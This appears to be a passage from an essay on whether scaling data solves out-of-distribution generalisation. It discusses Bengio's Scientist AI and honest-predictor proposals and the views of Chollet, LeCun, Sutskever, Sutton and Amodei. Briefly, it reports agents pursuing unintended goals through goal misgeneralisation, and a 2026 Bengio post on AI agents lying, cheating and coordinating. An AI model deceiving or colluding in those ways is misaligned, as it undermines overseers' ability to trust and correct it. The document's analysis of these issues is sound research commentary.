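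Goyal and Bengio also concede that extra examples can make up for a missing inductive bias, which weakens the claim that more data does not settle the problem. They describe inductive biases as "training data in disguise", since a good bias can greatly reduce the number of examples a learner needs. They add that even a good bias may help less on very large datasets. If so, the case for causal structure is largely that it reduces the need for data, and it is strongest where data from the new setting are scarce. A hospital with 200 images from its new scanner would benefit more than a company that can collect ten million.

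Data can replace bias only up to a point, though, because no number of recordings from the warm city could replace knowledge about snow. Goyal and Bengio also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no learning method is best for every possible problem. The theorem applies equally to the networks people already use, and it does not show whether those networks' existing biases, combined with data from much of the web, are good enough.

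### Scientist AI

Since 2023 Bengio's public work has centred on the safety of advanced AI, and he is now scientific director of LawZero, which works on his proposed alternative to current systems. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues worry chiefly about capable agents that pursue goals nobody intended. One route they describe is goal misgeneralisation, which is how the CoinRun agents failed. Distribution shift is therefore still part of the argument, as one cause of a larger danger.

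Their alternative, which they call Scientist AI, would explain the world and answer questions about it without pursuing goals of its own. One part, the world model, proposes theories that account for the data. A second, the inference machine, uses the theories to estimate how likely an answer is. Each theory gets a weight that depends on its length and on how well it predicts the data. If length is measured in bits,

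weight is proportional to 2^(−length) × P(data | theory)

and the final answer is the average over all the theories, by weight.

Suppose two theories about what a user wants, "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end", fit every training level and are equally long. Each has a weight of one half. If an action would certainly be harmful under the first theory and harmless under the second, the system reports a 50% chance of harm, whereas an ordinary network might settle on one theory and be confidently wrong. A separate safety check, called a guardrail, could then block the action. More levels of the same kind would fit both theories equally well, so the weights would not change and the system would still report a 50% chance of harm.

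The scheme's inductive bias is its preference for short theories, so its results depend heavily on how it measures length. If "go right" were ten bits shorter, about the information in two letters of the alphabet, its weight would be 1,024 times as large. The reported chance of harm would drop to 0.1%, although the data favour neither theory. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of language for writing theories matters, and that it remains an open question whether the Bayesian method is neutral enough between theories.

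The system can also average only over theories it has found. Bengio and colleagues compare the search to mapping mountains with only an altimeter, so that any peak nobody visits is left off the map. They suggest supplying all existing scientific theories as candidates, which would at least keep the system from missing ideas people have already had.

The 2025 paper gives data a smaller role than most current training does. The world model needs enough real observations to identify good theories, and it can then generate practice cases for the inference machine, including dangerous situations that are rare in the records. In Go, the paper's example, about a page of rules was enough to generate the games from which a program learned to beat every human player. The paper argues that once the world model has enough observations, computing power is the only limit on the inference machine. For a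 fleet with no recordings of snow, the usefulness of simulated snow would depend on how well the theory described tyres on ice. The paper also notes that researchers have tried these inference methods only on theories short enough for networks much smaller than today's leading ones.

### What the 2026 version assumes

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turns the proposal into a mathematical argument. The training data would mark most sentences as things somebody said, and only measurements, proofs and the results of computations as facts. Developers would train the predictor towards the ideal Bayesian answer given those data, and would never reward it for what happens after it answers. This is meant to prevent it from learning to steer events.

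The argument rests on the assumptions that at least one candidate causal model is correct, that the data become informative enough as they accumulate to reveal what can be learned about the causal structure, and that the laws governing future events are the same as those that governed similar past events. A ban on right turns would not violate the last assumption, because the ban is an event within the world that the laws describe. However, a predictor trained before the vote could give only a probability that the ban will pass.

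Bengio and colleagues write that the usual problem of getting from training to deployment "is turned into an optimization question" when the target is the best answer that the available data support. A perfectly trained predictor would be uncertain wherever the data were uninformative, and more computing would bring a real predictor closer to that ideal. They leave open whether a finite dataset contains enough information to recognise the hazards that matter, and their safety guarantee does not cover harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data.

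The accuracy argument also assumes that the trained network comes close to the ideal answer on the questions people ask after deployment. Those questions may differ from the ones it was trained on, and a network that is accurate on its training questions can fail on different ones.

Even if Scientist AI worked as intended, it would solve a different problem from the one in the two claims. A classifier that reports low confidence on images from an unfamiliar scanner is safer than one that is confidently wrong, but it has not generalised. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that neural networks will always make mistakes and that his system could reject questions when it detected that its answer was unreliable. The system would have to identify those questions first, and the detectors in earlier tests often failed at this kind of task.

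The main problem in Bengio's recent writing is hidden goals. His September 2026 post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, traces the year's incidents to two features of training: models imitate text by people who had goals of their own, and reinforcement learning then rewards the models for achieving results. The 2026 paper still describes a network's quick, intuitive answers as potentially "brittle out of distribution", but this older concern is now one of several sources of error that a safe design has to contain.

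### Chollet, LeCun and Sutskever

François Chollet reached a similar diagnosis while asking how to measure intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which introduced the ARC benchmark, he argued that skill at a task reveals little about a system's ability to generalise, because a developer can produce almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it started with. His argument allows that data could solve every practical problem a developer anticipates. He objected that the developer would then deserve the credit for the solution, and the system would be no better prepared for problems the developer had not anticipated.

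LeCun shares Bengio's view that scaling is not enough but puts more emphasis on the kind of data. The joint lecture explains that a label for one of 1,000 kinds of object carries at most log₂(1,000), or about 10, bits of information, while a video carries far more about how the world behaves. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun proposed learning a world model from such observation, with a network that predicts an abstract summary of what comes next instead of every pixel. He wants to change both the learner and the data, so if his approach succeeded, it would not be clear which change had mattered.

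Ilya Sutskever's doubts attracted attention because he had done so much to establish scaling, first as a co-author of AlexNet and then as a founder of OpenAI. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said current models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but would probably have a less successful career than a talented student who practised for 100 hours. He thought a hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform what the models can do.

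Sutskever, LeCun and Bengio all cite how quickly people learn to drive. The comparison is imperfect because a 17-year-old learner has spent years watching roads, and evolution had already supplied the eyes and much of the brain's wiring. People may generalise well partly because their "training data" were broad. A few hours of lessons also provide data from the new setting, so the example is better evidence for fast adaptation than for generalising without such data.

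### The case for scale

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wrote the best-known argument against building human ideas into AI systems. *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) reviews chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, he argues, researchers made quick progress by programming in what they knew, but were then outperformed by search and learning, general methods that could use ever more computing power. A defender of scale could argue that the extra biases Bengio lists will be outperformed in the same way. Bengio and Hu themselves warn against building in knowledge at the expense of scalability, and their own design calls for a very large network to do the inference.

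Sutton's essay is about computation, however, and he doesn't argue that a fixed dataset can prepare a system for every setting. In a September 2025 interview with Patel, he criticised large language models, said the field lacks methods that reliably produce good generalisation, and argued for systems that keep learning from their own experience. This argument for continual adaptation is fairly close to Bengio's position in 2019.

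Researchers at the AI companies have offered more direct evidence for scale. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) tested OpenAI's models on kinds of text that differed from their training data. As the models improved on familiar text, they improved on the other kinds at nearly the same rate, but a roughly constant gap remained. Like the straight lines for image classifiers, this result gives developers good reason to keep scaling. The gap doesn't measure how much of the error came from the shift, because some kinds of text are harder for any model to predict.

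Dario Amodei, who co-wrote that paper and now runs Anthropic, argued for broad training data in a February 2026 interview with Patel. He said early language models trained on narrow collections of text generalised poorly, and did much better once developers trained them on a broad sweep of the web. He expects reinforcement learning to generalise better too as the range of training tasks grows. If he is right, varied training data can provide much of the generalisation that Bengio wants to get from extra structure. The experiments on CLIP support the claim that broad data helps, but complicate the idea that it reduces the need for extra structure, because much of CLIP's success on sketches came from having seen sketches in training.

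### A survey about general intelligence

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, included a survey of 475 people in a March 2025 report on the future of AI research. About two-thirds of them worked in universities. Seventy-six percent said it was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would succeed in yielding artificial general intelligence.

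The question is about general intelligence, not out-of-distribution generalisation. A respondent who thinks general intelligence requires a body or a lasting memory could doubt that scaling will produce it, and still expect enough data to make X-ray classifiers reliable in every hospital. "Scaling up" also covers models and computing, not just data. Respondents may have disagreed about which approaches counted as current, since models trained to reason at length were only months old.

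With 475 answers, the standard error on the 76% is about two percentage points, but only if the respondents resemble a random sample of AI researchers. They volunteered, and company researchers, who see the results of the largest training runs first, were a minority. More replies from similar volunteers would not have made the sample more representative.

Researchers' opinions are more useful about what they have already tried. Bengio, LeCun, Chollet and Sutskever all report that systems learn less from each example than people do, which they have observed for years. Their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent judgements would be, because they know the same experiments and two of them wrote the lecture together. They favour different remedies, and several lead organisations built around their own. Amodei has a similar stake in scaling.

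These researchers' forecasts have a mixed record. In 2021 the Turing lecture described the use of deep learning for deliberate, step-by-step tasks as still "in its infancy". Five years later, models that write out their reasoning solve nearly all the puzzles in the second version of ARC-AGI. Bengio was right that deliberate steps would help, but the models learned to reason this way through training on text and reinforcement learning, without the separate causal modules he had proposed.
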